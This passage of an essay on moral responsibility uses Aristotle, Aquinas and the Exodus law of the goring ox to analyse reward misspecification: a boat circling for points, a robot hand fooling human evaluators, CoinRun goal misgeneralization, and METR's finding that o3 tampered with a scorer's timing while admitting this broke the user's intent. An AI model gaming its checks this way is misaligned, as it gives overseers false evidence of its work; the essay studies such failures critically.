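The researchers could instead have announced that their program beat human players by 20 percent at a boat-racing game, without mentioning the lagoon. The number would have been accurate, but readers would have thought the program was good at racing. That would have been a moral fault, and a literalist one, because the researchers would have kept to the letter of a benchmark while knowingly defeating its purpose.

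Aquinas also quotes Aristotle's remark that in a craft it is better to go wrong on purpose than by accident, while in morals it is worse. For example, in the gridworld version of the race, Leike and colleagues deliberately gave their agent a faulty reward to see what it would do, so the fault doesn't count against their skill. OpenAI's researchers went wrong by accident, which reflects worse on their skill but not on their character.

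This division leaves out the builder who means to put up a safe bridge but never checks the bolts. Because he intends a good work, the division should count him only as a bad builder, yet most people would also blame him as a man. Aquinas's account of careless ignorance covers him, since he could and should have checked. How much checking a person owes depends partly on the stakes, and the stakes of a video game score are low, closer to those of returning a blanket than of returning a sword.

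Experts also often get reward functions wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to write a reward function for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps, could eat only when it was not thirsty, and was meant to spend as few steps as possible hungry. 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward function for which the policy earning the most reward was not the one they wanted.

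Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to a misunderstanding about what a reward is. The experts tended to rate how good each situation was compared with the others, but a learning algorithm adds the rewards up. Invented numbers show how that can go wrong. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for each step on which the agent is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. The ranking looks sensible. But an agent that stands by the water and keeps drinking earns about

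200 × 0.9 = 180.

An agent that does what the expert wants might walk 6 steps from the water to the food, eat for 4 steps, become thirsty, and walk 6 steps back. Each round trip takes 16 steps and earns

(6 × 0.9) + (4 × 1) + (6 × 0) = 9.4,

which comes to about 118 points over the 200 steps. Training would favour the agent that never eats.

If more than half of a group of experts can fail on a small grid, a single faulty reward function is poor evidence that its author was careless, though it is still a mistake. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. People who work this way discover that a reward is wrong by watching what a program does with it, which is how OpenAI found out about the lagoon.

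### Whose circling was it?

Aquinas holds that an action properly belongs to the principal agent, not to the instrument. People credit a building to the builder rather than to his tools, because his will puts the tools to work. If the program was OpenAI's instrument, the circling was OpenAI's action. This sounds odd, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the boat to circle.

The boat's circling is the researchers' doing, just as when a carpenter's chisel skids and gouges a table, the gouge is his doing even though he never meant to make it. He may have been careless, or he may have hit a knot that no one could have seen, so knowing that the gouge is his doesn't tell us whether to blame him. Aquinas's builder gets the house he wanted, so applying the principle to unwanted results goes beyond that example. But it fits Aquinas's view that what happens when people use non-rational things belongs to the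 people.

By the same principle, the game's makers are not to blame, at least for the circling. The principal agent is whoever puts the instrument to work, and a toolmaker does not build the houses that others build with his hammers. The makers of CoastRunners supplied a score, and OpenAI used it as a reward.

A trained program is an unusual tool, though, because its users have much less control over it than a craftsman has over an axe. In another of Aquinas's examples, an axe cuts wood because it is sharp, but it makes a couch only because a craftsman guides it. Nobody guided the boat's turns in this way, and the researchers learned about the lagoon only after the program had steered the boat there. They may therefore be less to blame for this particular result, but they also have more reason to watch the program closely. The blame does not pass to the program, because its users' lack of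 control does not give it a will.

### The lawgiver's excuse

The researchers could defend themselves as Aristotle defended lawgivers. In Book 5 of his *Ethics*, he says that every law is universal, but on some matters no universal statement is correct. In those cases the law follows what is usually true, and the lawgiver knows that it will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle thinks the law is no worse for this, because the error lies in the nature of its subject, the irregularity of human affairs.

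Aquinas uses the same thought to answer the objection that a wise lawgiver can put his intention into words, so his subjects should simply follow the words. He replies that nobody is wise enough to think of every case, and that even a lawgiver who could should not list them all, because the list would confuse people. He should write the law for what usually happens. Elsewhere in the same question, Aquinas says that a rule is useful because it covers many things, and that having as many rules as cases would be like having none.

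OpenAI's researchers could rightly say that the score suits the usual player, that the lagoon is an exception, and that nobody can list every exception. But this defense is incomplete, because Aristotle goes on to say in the chapter *Of equity* that when an exception turns up, it is right to make good the deficiency as the lawgiver himself would. He also says that the lawgiver "fails and is in error" by speaking without qualification, a few lines after denying that the defect lies in him. These statements are compatible if the lawgiver's omission is harmless as long as somebody can correct it.

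In Aquinas's besieged city, the lawgiver can leave out the case of the fleeing captains because a guard with *epikeia* will correct the law by opening the gates for them. Suppose the lawgiver replaces the guards with a mechanism that shuts the gates when a siege begins and can't open them until it ends. If the captains die outside, he can't say that he wrote the rule for the usual case and relied on good sense for the rest, because he removed the guards who could have exercised it.

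Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas draws this conclusion. Their laws governed human beings, so they had no reason to ask whether the excuse still holds when those subject to a law can't correct it. But the conclusion seems to follow from their reasons, because it is safe to leave gaps in a rule only if someone can fill them, and the boat could not.

Aquinas gives this some support when he says that a law should suit the condition of the people under it, so the law for children differs from the law for adults. He is arguing for leniency, since most people are not virtuous enough to obey a law against every vice. But the same principle covers someone who applies a rule made for one kind of subject to another. The CoastRunners score suits players who understand racing, and OpenAI's researchers gave it to a program that didn't understand racing.

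The excuse is also weak because the lagoon was not a rare case for the boat. In a siege, the enemy chases the captains towards the gates only by chance. But in training, an exception that scores higher than the usual case can become the usual case. The boat came to spend its time in a place that most human players probably passed by. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a small error in the specification matters more as algorithms improve. A designer therefore can't predict how often a rule will fail with a machine from how rarely it has failed with people.

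People also look for exceptions in rules such as tax law. But a taxpayer who uses a loophole can usually see what the law was for, so he may share the blame with whoever drafted it. The boat cannot understand what its score was for, so the blame falls entirely on the people who chose the score.

A designer needs a safeguard, such as a person beside the mechanical gate who can force it open, but does not need to foresee every case, which is impossible for engineers and lawgivers alike. OpenAI's researchers more or less provided this safeguard. They looked at a boat with a very high score and judged that it was not racing, which the boat could not do. They made this judgment after the boat had started circling, which was soon enough for a video game.

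### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, offer a more recent version of the lawgiver's excuse. They compare a reward function to a contract between a principal who wants something done and an agent who does it. A complete contract would specify what the agent gets for every action in every situation. Real contracts almost never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys his crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

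Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for faults in reward functions. People can't think of everything, and trying takes time and money. Courts can't verify some things the parties care about, and there are likewise some rewards that no known method can learn from. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and designers may likewise plan to revise a reward. In OpenAI's case, the word "assumed" suggests that the researchers didn't think of the lagoon. They may also have used the game's existing score because a better reward would have taken work.

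Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This is a claim about reward functions in general, and it does not excuse every particular fault. A publisher knows that any long book will contain misprints, but he should still catch one in the title. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also allow that some misspecified rewards are plain design errors. They mention the boat as a case that its designers did not anticipate, which could make it either an unavoidable fault or a design error. If faults are predictable in general, designers have a reason to plan for them even when they can't predict any particular one.

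Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are most interested in how people manage with incomplete contracts. Suppose someone hires a woman to carry boxes across a room and pays her for each box. If a vase is in her way, she walks round it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's implied terms, which come from law and custom. If she breaks the vase, she may lose money or her job, or feel ashamed. She can also tell when the implied terms change. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, she may rightly decide that nobody cares about the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase in both cases.

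The woman fills the gaps in her contract as the guard does in the law of the gates, so the comparison with contracts supports the argument about the lawgiver. People can write incomplete contracts because the other party can fill the gaps, but a designer who copies such a contract into a reward function gets only its express terms.

Her good sense is not quite *epikeia*, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it as common sense about which actions society will punish, and they count the shame people learn to feel on their own as punishment. Aquinas says that law guides good people but does not coerce them, because they already want what it requires. A guard who opens the gates only because he fears punishment for the captains' deaths does the right thing without having the virtue. In most cities he would act as a guard with *epikeia* would. But in a city that hanged anyone who touched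 the gates during a siege, he would keep them shut, while a guard with *epikeia* would see that he ought to open them.

Economists also have some advice about gaps that would not have helped OpenAI. A teacher paid by her pupils' test scores may spend her time on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can be better, because teachers have other reasons to teach well. Like an incomplete law, it relies on someone who already cares about the purpose. If OpenAI had given its program the same reward whatever it did, the program would have learned nothing about racing.

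### The brick and the hand

The robot arm that flipped its Lego block came from an experiment by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a brick and stack it on another. At first they rewarded only a finished stack, and the arm made no progress because random movements hardly ever produce one. So they added smaller rewards for earlier stages. One version gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

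Popov and colleagues needed a measurable sign that the arm had grasped the brick, and they used height. Their published reward function counts a brick as grasped once it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it. While designing these rewards, they mistakenly calculated the grasping reward from the brick's underside, which is why flipping the brick earned the reward.

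In another of their attempts, the arm picked up the brick but would not stack it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues warn that "great care must be taken" with reward functions and that a small mistake can make learning fail completely. They found their own mistakes by watching the arm, and their final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials.

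The flipped brick is a simpler case of craft error than the boat. Popov and colleagues wrote the reward themselves for a machine that was meant to stack bricks, rather than borrowing a rule that had worked elsewhere. Their error was choosing a poor proxy for stacking.

A designer can try to avoid bad proxies by asking people to judge the behaviour directly. OpenAI suggested this remedy after the boat case, and six months later its *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a method the company had developed with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system then looks for a reward function that would explain the person's choices and trains the program on it.

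Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the mathematics. The system predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, it estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first clip as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 73 percent. When people's choices don't match the predictions, the system adjusts the predicted rewards. Nobody has to write down what a good backflip is, as long as people can recognise one.

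The method let OpenAI train a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 judgments. But in another task, a robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. On camera it seemed to be grasping the object, so the evaluators approved.

The evaluators knew that the robot was supposed to grasp the object and judged the clips by that purpose, so they were not being literalists, but they were wrong about what they saw. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues describe, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched clips one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each comparison. If the grasping task worked the same way, the evaluators of the grasping robot could hardly have known how far the hand was from the object, and their ignorance would excuse them.

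The craft error therefore belongs mainly to the researchers, who decided what the evaluators would see. They corrected it by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", and the evaluators did believe something false. But for Aquinas, a craftsman deserves moral blame when he intends to make a bad work that deceives someone, and nobody intended this one.

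Human judgment was a proxy too. The training rewarded whatever looked like grasping to someone watching through one camera. What looks like grasping usually is grasping, just as a high score usually accompanies racing.

### The coin

A program can also go wrong when its reward function is exactly right. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach.

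The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, running to the right and going for the coin had always earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was intended. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

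An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, which makes success rates misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The ordinary agent was not seeking the coin, since it kept moving right past it, and its slightly higher rate could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

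The remedy was to change the training levels while keeping the same reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere in it. The fault was therefore in the training environment, which gave the agent no reason to distinguish a coin from the end of a level.

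CoinRun's agent is not a literalist, though it may look like one because it too does something skilful and pointless. Its reward is for getting the coin, but it runs past the coin and earns nothing. It therefore fails to follow even the letter of its reward function, which the boat did while defeating the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, so in their terms one could say that the CoinRun task was misspecified. The agent's behaviour still would not be specification gaming, which requires the behaviour to satisfy the specification.

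A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder to classify. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, and a reward for reaching yellow lines fits either goal. A person could have asked which they meant, but the agent could not, so its choice depended on which features its training had happened to favour.

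Langosco and colleagues set out to produce these failures and succeeded, so they were not even guilty of a craft error. Someone who wanted a coin collector and trained it only on levels with the coin at the end would have made a craft error. He could not use Aristotle's excuse for lawgivers, though, because his rule would have had no exceptions. It would have rewarded the right thing on every level, including the ones where the agent ran past the coin.

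## The ox known to gore: when a person answers for what an irrational agent does

The book of Exodus has a law for an ox that gores someone to death. If the ox has never gored anyone before, the people stone it and the owner goes free. But if it was in the habit of goring, and the owner had been warned and did not pen it in, he must die as well, though the next verse lets him pay a ransom instead.

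The two oxen did the same thing, and neither understood it. Their owners differ only in what they had heard beforehand and how they responded. OpenAI's boat understood no more than an ox does, so the law suggests judging the people behind such a program by what they had reason to expect from it.

### What the owner should have foreseen

Aquinas discusses this law in the *Summa* article *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice?* An objector points out that the owner would not have been put to death if the ox had got loose but killed nobody. The objector concludes that, since the punishment depends on the result, the result must have made the owner's fault greater. Aquinas replies that a death like this follows from the nature of the cause, and that the owner ought to foresee it.

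This reply rests on a general rule. If someone foresees bad results and goes ahead anyway, they make his act worse because they show how set on it he was. Results he does not foresee also make the act worse if they follow from its nature and usually occur. Unforeseen results that follow rarely and by accident make no difference.

In the same article, a man gives money to a beggar, who spends it on something wicked. The gift was still good, because results cannot turn a good act into a bad one. So the rule only determines how far results add to an existing fault. The ox's owner was already at fault, before anyone died, for leaving a dangerous animal loose.

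Aquinas says more about that kind of fault in an article on killing by chance, which follows *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* in the *Summa*. Chance events are not voluntary, so in themselves they are not sins. But a man who fails to remove a danger that he ought to remove is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide" if someone dies of it. This applies whether he was doing something unlawful or doing something lawful without enough care. Aquinas's example of carelessness is Lamech, a figure in Genesis who, according to Jewish tradition, killed a man he mistook for a wild beast.

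A commentary in Mere Orthodoxy notes that the Latin here is hard to follow. Aquinas describes someone who removes an obstacle and, in the next sentence, someone who does not remove a danger. An owner could fit either description, since he might have opened the pen or never built one.

Steven Jensen, writing about Aquinas on omissions, explains that a person answers for a failure to act only if its cause was voluntary. Someone who misses Mass because a car hit him on the way to church has not sinned. Likewise, an owner who broke his leg on the way to shut the gate would not be to blame for the open gate, unless he had already put the job off for a week.

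Keeping an ox and training a program to play a game are both lawful, so responsibility for any harm depends on whether the person took enough care. Someone who trains a program to empty strangers' bank accounts has fewer excuses. In *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm?*, Aquinas says that a man whose act is unlawful is punishable even for accidental harm he neither foresaw nor intended, because he neglected to consider what might happen.

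### How often a goring ox gores

The phrase "in the majority of cases" fits the ox badly. Even a vicious ox that wanders loose all year kills nobody on most days. If unforeseen results counted only when they followed more often than not, an owner who had forgotten the warning could argue that a death was unlikely. Aquinas would surely reject this defense. When he replies to the objection about the ox, he mentions the nature of the cause and what the owner ought to foresee, but not how often the harm occurs.

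In a recent essay on which effects Aquinas holds people responsible for, Jordan McFadden argues that an effect can belong to an act in itself even if nobody intends it and it does not usually follow. This depends on what the act, by its own nature, tends towards when someone applies it to a particular thing. Letting a goring ox loose tends towards a goring whenever there is a passer-by, even on a road that few people use.

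This reading also suits training a program on a score. Such training tends towards whatever raises the score, which was circling in CoastRunners and may well be racing in a game with no lagoon. If McFadden is right, the circling belonged to the act of training on that score, even if most games have no such lagoon. If frequency is what matters, we would first need to know how many scores have a loophole, which nobody has counted.

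McFadden also draws the less comfortable conclusion that Aquinas is committed to resultant moral luck, meaning that what a person answers for can depend on how things happen to turn out. Suppose two owners ignore the same warning and leave their gates open on the same night. One ox kills a child and the other harms nobody. Only the first owner has a death to answer for, although the second was just as careless. Many people find this unfair. Aquinas could at least say that both owners are guilty of carelessness, and carelessness matters most in judging a designer whose program has so far hurt nobody.

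### Every ox has horns

The owner in Exodus knew his ox's history, but a designer with a new reward function has no such history, so it would help to know in advance whether the function can mislead a program. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it nearly always can, in a strict sense of "can".

They compare a proxy with a "true" reward function, which stands for what the designer really wants. Write J₁(π) for the total that a policy π earns on average under the true reward, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the proxy. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

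J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If training moved from π′ to π, the designer would see the score go up while the thing he wanted got worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under the proxy and 1 by the owner's values, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 2 by the owner's values. But a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because its scores never put two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner's.

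That holds as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it fails if the robot can also choose at random. If it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it earns 0.5 on average under both reward functions. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward function. The coin toss scores higher under the proxy, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen, so the pair is hackable.

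Skalse and colleagues show that this happens in general. Their abstract puts the result starkly. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose by chance, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward can't mislead a program because it can't teach it anything. (The body of the paper allows one more case, in which the two functions rank all policies identically, for example because one is simply double the other.)

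The proof depends on the fact that a policy's average total is a sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. A policy that leaves everything partly to chance can shift its frequencies a little in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two reward functions rank all policies alike, or one of them is constant, some small shift will raise one total and lower the other.

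This shows that a proxy and a purpose can diverge, but not that they often do, or that training will lead an agent to a case where they do. Nobody expects a cleaning robot to settle on tossing a coin to decide what to do about the attic. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is conservative, and they prove that for any finite set of policies there are some unhackable pairs of reward functions in which neither function is constant and the two rank the policies differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive".

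The theorem shows that practically every proxy reward can be hacked, much as practically every ox has horns. But the law in Exodus depends on whether the ox has gored, and the corresponding evidence about proxies has to come from experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Because they built the proxies to look for the problem, five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail. Still, the result makes it hard to call such failures rare accidents, especially as most of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues also got a reward wrong.

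Pan and colleagues also found that the failure can be sudden. The proxy and the true reward both rise for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. So a program's good behaviour early in training is weak evidence of how it will behave later, unlike an old ox's ten quiet years.

### What designers had heard by 2016, 2020 and 2026

By the time OpenAI's researchers trained their boat in 2016, a well-read researcher could have known that proxies sometimes go wrong. Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a measure tends to make it less reliable, dates from 1975. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was supposed to generate its own.

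But these warnings were scattered, and none of them was about boat races. The researchers were like an owner who has heard that oxen in other villages sometimes gore people. They ran their agent inside a video game, watched what it did, and reported it publicly. That hardly seems careless, so their craft error does not become a moral fault. By Aquinas's rule, the results then have no fault to make worse, and the only results were collisions between simulated boats.

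By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 cases in a public list. In one, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They called such behaviours common and the problem "far from solved". They also warned that when an assumption lets a program go wrong, it often concerns a detail the designer never thought of.

A designer in 2020 might still have said that none of the 60 cases was his. Under the law in Exodus, the owner of an ox that has never gored goes free, even though everybody knows that some oxen gore. On this argument, the designer of a newly trained program can never count as warned, because the program has no history.

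This objection is serious, but I think it is wrong about why the ox's history matters. The owner is excused for the first goring because most oxen are placid, so he had no reason to expect it. If half the oxen in a herd had gored someone, their owner could hardly excuse himself by saying that this one had been quiet so far. English common law used to make a similar distinction. The keeper of a dog answered for a bite only if he knew the dog was vicious, but the law presumed that anybody who kept a tiger knew it was dangerous. The designer also knows that the danger, a tendency to exploit the score, comes from the training method, which his program shares with the 60 on the list.

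By 2026 the warnings were much stronger. Designers had the theorem, the experiments, and several years of research on how to repair faulty rewards. Çağatan and Zhao were putting language models into copies of the boat race to see whether they would circle, which makes sense only if people half expect them to. A designer who trained a program on a proxy that year, and gave it power to do harm, could not say that he had no way of knowing what kind of thing might happen.

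By then, many designers actually knew, rather than merely having the means of knowing. To illustrate harm that is foreseen but not intended, Aquinas describes a man who takes a short cut through a field on his way to commit fornication. He damages the crops, though he would prefer not to. The damage makes his sin worse because it shows how strongly he wants to commit it. The parallel is loose, since releasing a program isn't a sin in itself. But a company that expects its program to do some damage, and releases it early to beat a competitor, can't excuse itself by saying it never wanted the damage.

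The theorem also limits what anyone can demand of a designer. If practically every proxy is hackable, due care can't require writing an unhackable one, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A designer can aim for more modest guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward, and proves that, under certain conditions, the repaired reward and the true one never rank these two in opposite orders. The designer can also watch what the program does as well as its score, and keep the means to stop it.

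### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that we hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because he controls it. But once a machine changes its behaviour by learning, Matthias argued, nobody can predict, even in principle, what it will do, so nobody has enough control over it to answer for the results. He thought society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no person meets the conditions for blame.

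Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Suppose such a weapon decides by itself to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. But the programmers may have clearly warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, the officer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

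The owner of the ox can't predict its behavior exactly either, because an ox moves itself, learns from experience and has moods. He doesn't know whom it will gore, or when or where. He knows only that an ox like this one, loose among people, is liable to hurt somebody, and both Exodus and Aquinas treat that as enough to hold him responsible. Matthias argues that because nobody can predict what the machine will do, nobody answers for it. This follows only if blame requires predicting the particular act. If it requires predicting only the kind of act, a designer who has been warned can meet that requirement.

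Matthias could reply that the owner of the ox had a pen. A learning machine may have no equivalent, because it can pass every test and then behave differently once in use, as the sudden collapses in training suggest. But a man who owns an animal that no pen will hold can still decide not to bring it to town. Likewise, people can control whether they release a program even where they have little control over what it does next.

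The same answer works against much of Sparrow's argument. If the programmers warned the officer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, he is like someone who bought an ox after the seller told him it gores. That owner is responsible even though he didn't choose the victim, so the officer can be responsible even though he didn't choose the target. Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas as stricter still, holding that it is unlawful to cause the death of innocent people in any way that one foresees or could foresee, whether or not one intends it. He presents this as a sharp break with the rest of the just war tradition. On that reading, the officer would do wrong by sending out a weapon that he could foresee would kill innocent people. Sparrow would still be right that the officer should not use it, but the reason would no longer be that nobody is responsible.

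In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms from machines are blameless, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real problem is machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable. The law of the ox implies something close to this, and the unacceptable risk there is the open gate.

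The law also has a blameless case, in which an ox kills someone the first time it gores and the owner goes free. One could call this a responsibility gap, though a death by lightning leaves the same gap. Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether such gaps are as worrying as people suppose. They may bother people partly because, as John Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, people want someone to punish after a harm, and a robot is not a fit object for punishment. In Exodus the people stone the ox even when its owner is innocent. Perhaps they only want to be rid of a dangerous animal, but they may also want something to punish.

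### Shared work and new kinds of failure

The ox has one owner, who both hears the warning and can shut the gate. In a company, these roles often belong to different people. An engineer may notice that a program has found a loophole but have no authority to stop its release. If she tells her manager, the manager is now in the owner's position. If she says nothing because the release is near, she is at fault for her silence, even though she could not have stopped the release herself.

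Catholic moral theologians use the principle of cooperation to judge people who contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. Albino Barrera thinks it is unsuitable for harms that build up from many people's uncoordinated choices in a market. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, defends it as better than Barrera's alternative. The principle would help in a case where a manager ignores the engineer's warning and colleagues who know this go on preparing the release. But it requires a wrongdoer to cooperate with, and some failures may not have one.

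Suppose one team writes a reward that gives a robot points for each delivery. Another team builds the warehouse software, which lets the robot cancel a delivery and make it again. Each team does its work properly, but neither knows what the other has done, and the robot delivers the same parcel 400 times. The loophole comes from combining the two pieces of work, so neither team had a warning about its own part. Someone should have checked how the parts fit together, and if this was nobody's job, the fault lies with whoever divided up the work. That person had every reason to expect a loophole somewhere, even if he could not have said where. The blame begins to weaken only when nobody divided up the work, as when a program combines pieces that strangers published years apart, though even then somebody chose to combine them.

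Responsibility is harder to judge when a failure is of a new kind, because it depends on how broadly one describes the kind. If a warning that "something may go wrong" were enough, every owner would be guilty of every failure, but nobody could have been warned in advance that the boat would circle in that particular lagoon. The sensible test is whether a careful person would have known from the warning what to do. An owner who hears that his ox gores knows to build a pen, but he has not been given a reason to check the animal for disease.

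By this test, the list of 60 cases gave designers reason to watch what a program does as well as how it scores. It gave them much less reason to expect a failure like that of the CoinRun agent, which learned to run past the coin even though the reward was right. The remedy was to move the coin around during training, which someone who had read only about faulty rewards would have had little reason to think of. A designer who made this mistake with a useful machine in 2019 might have been like the owner whose ox gored for the first time. After Langosco and colleagues published their experiments in 2021, the same mistake was harder to excuse.

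Sometimes a warning comes before any accident. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described an imaginary system for directing traffic that learns to nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, instead of giving them useful directions. A designer who had read this would have known to check whether his users' preferences were changing.

More often, though, the warning comes from an accident, and other people learn of it only if someone reports it, as OpenAI did with its boat. If a company hides the first failure of a new kind, other designers can honestly plead ignorance when their own programs fail the same way, and the company should answer for some of the harm that follows.

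## Language models that can say what a task is for

The program that steered the CoastRunners boat could not explain what a race is for, because it produced only steering actions. Most of the systems that researchers now find gaming their objectives are language models, which can answer such questions, often quite well.

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. If the task is to write software, for example, the reward may depend on whether the software passes tests. This second stage works much as the boat's training did, but by then the language model has already learned from many pages about races, exams and people who cheat in them.

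The boat had no grasp of purpose. Evidence since 2025 suggests that the systems that game their objectives now do, at least if grasping a purpose means being able to state it and to tell which actions defeat it. It is harder to say whether that amounts to knowledge in Aquinas's sense.

### Asking a model about its own cheating

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes what OpenAI's model o3 did with difficult programming tasks. One task was to write a very fast program for a certain calculation. The scorer would time the program and compare its answer with the correct one. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and kept the scorer from timing the work properly.

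After one hack of this sort, the researchers asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hack did fit what the user wanted.

METR contrasts this with the boat, whose program could not have known that it was gaming anything. o3 could describe the behaviour its makers did not want, explain what was wrong with it, and then behave that way. It behaved that way in only 0.7 percent of runs on one large collection of tasks, but on one task from another collection it eventually did so in every run. The researchers suspect that the difference was partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection.

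They also tried to stop o3 from cheating by adding different sentences to its instructions. They picked a task on which it often cheated and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026) reprints the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs under the original instructions, in 16 when they asked it not to cheat, and in 14 when they asked it not to reward hack. It planned to cheat in another 14 when they told it that scientists would use the work against Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts, and in 19 when they asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences may be chance, but o3 planned to cheat in most runs of every version.

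People who did METR's tasks earned money for high scores, and the researchers know of only one who cheated as the models did. (People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that.)

o3 may have treated the tasks as a kind of game in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. METR raises this possibility, and a later benchmark gives it some support. As Rogero reports, Kunvar Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of cheating episodes in 2026 and took this to suggest that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that really did so would be like a keeper who knows what the law of deposits is for but misjudges the man at the door. It would have some grasp of purpose and get the particular case wrong. That can't be the whole explanation of o3, given its ten answers of "no", but it may explain the tasks on which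 it answered "yes".

### Tests that contradict the task

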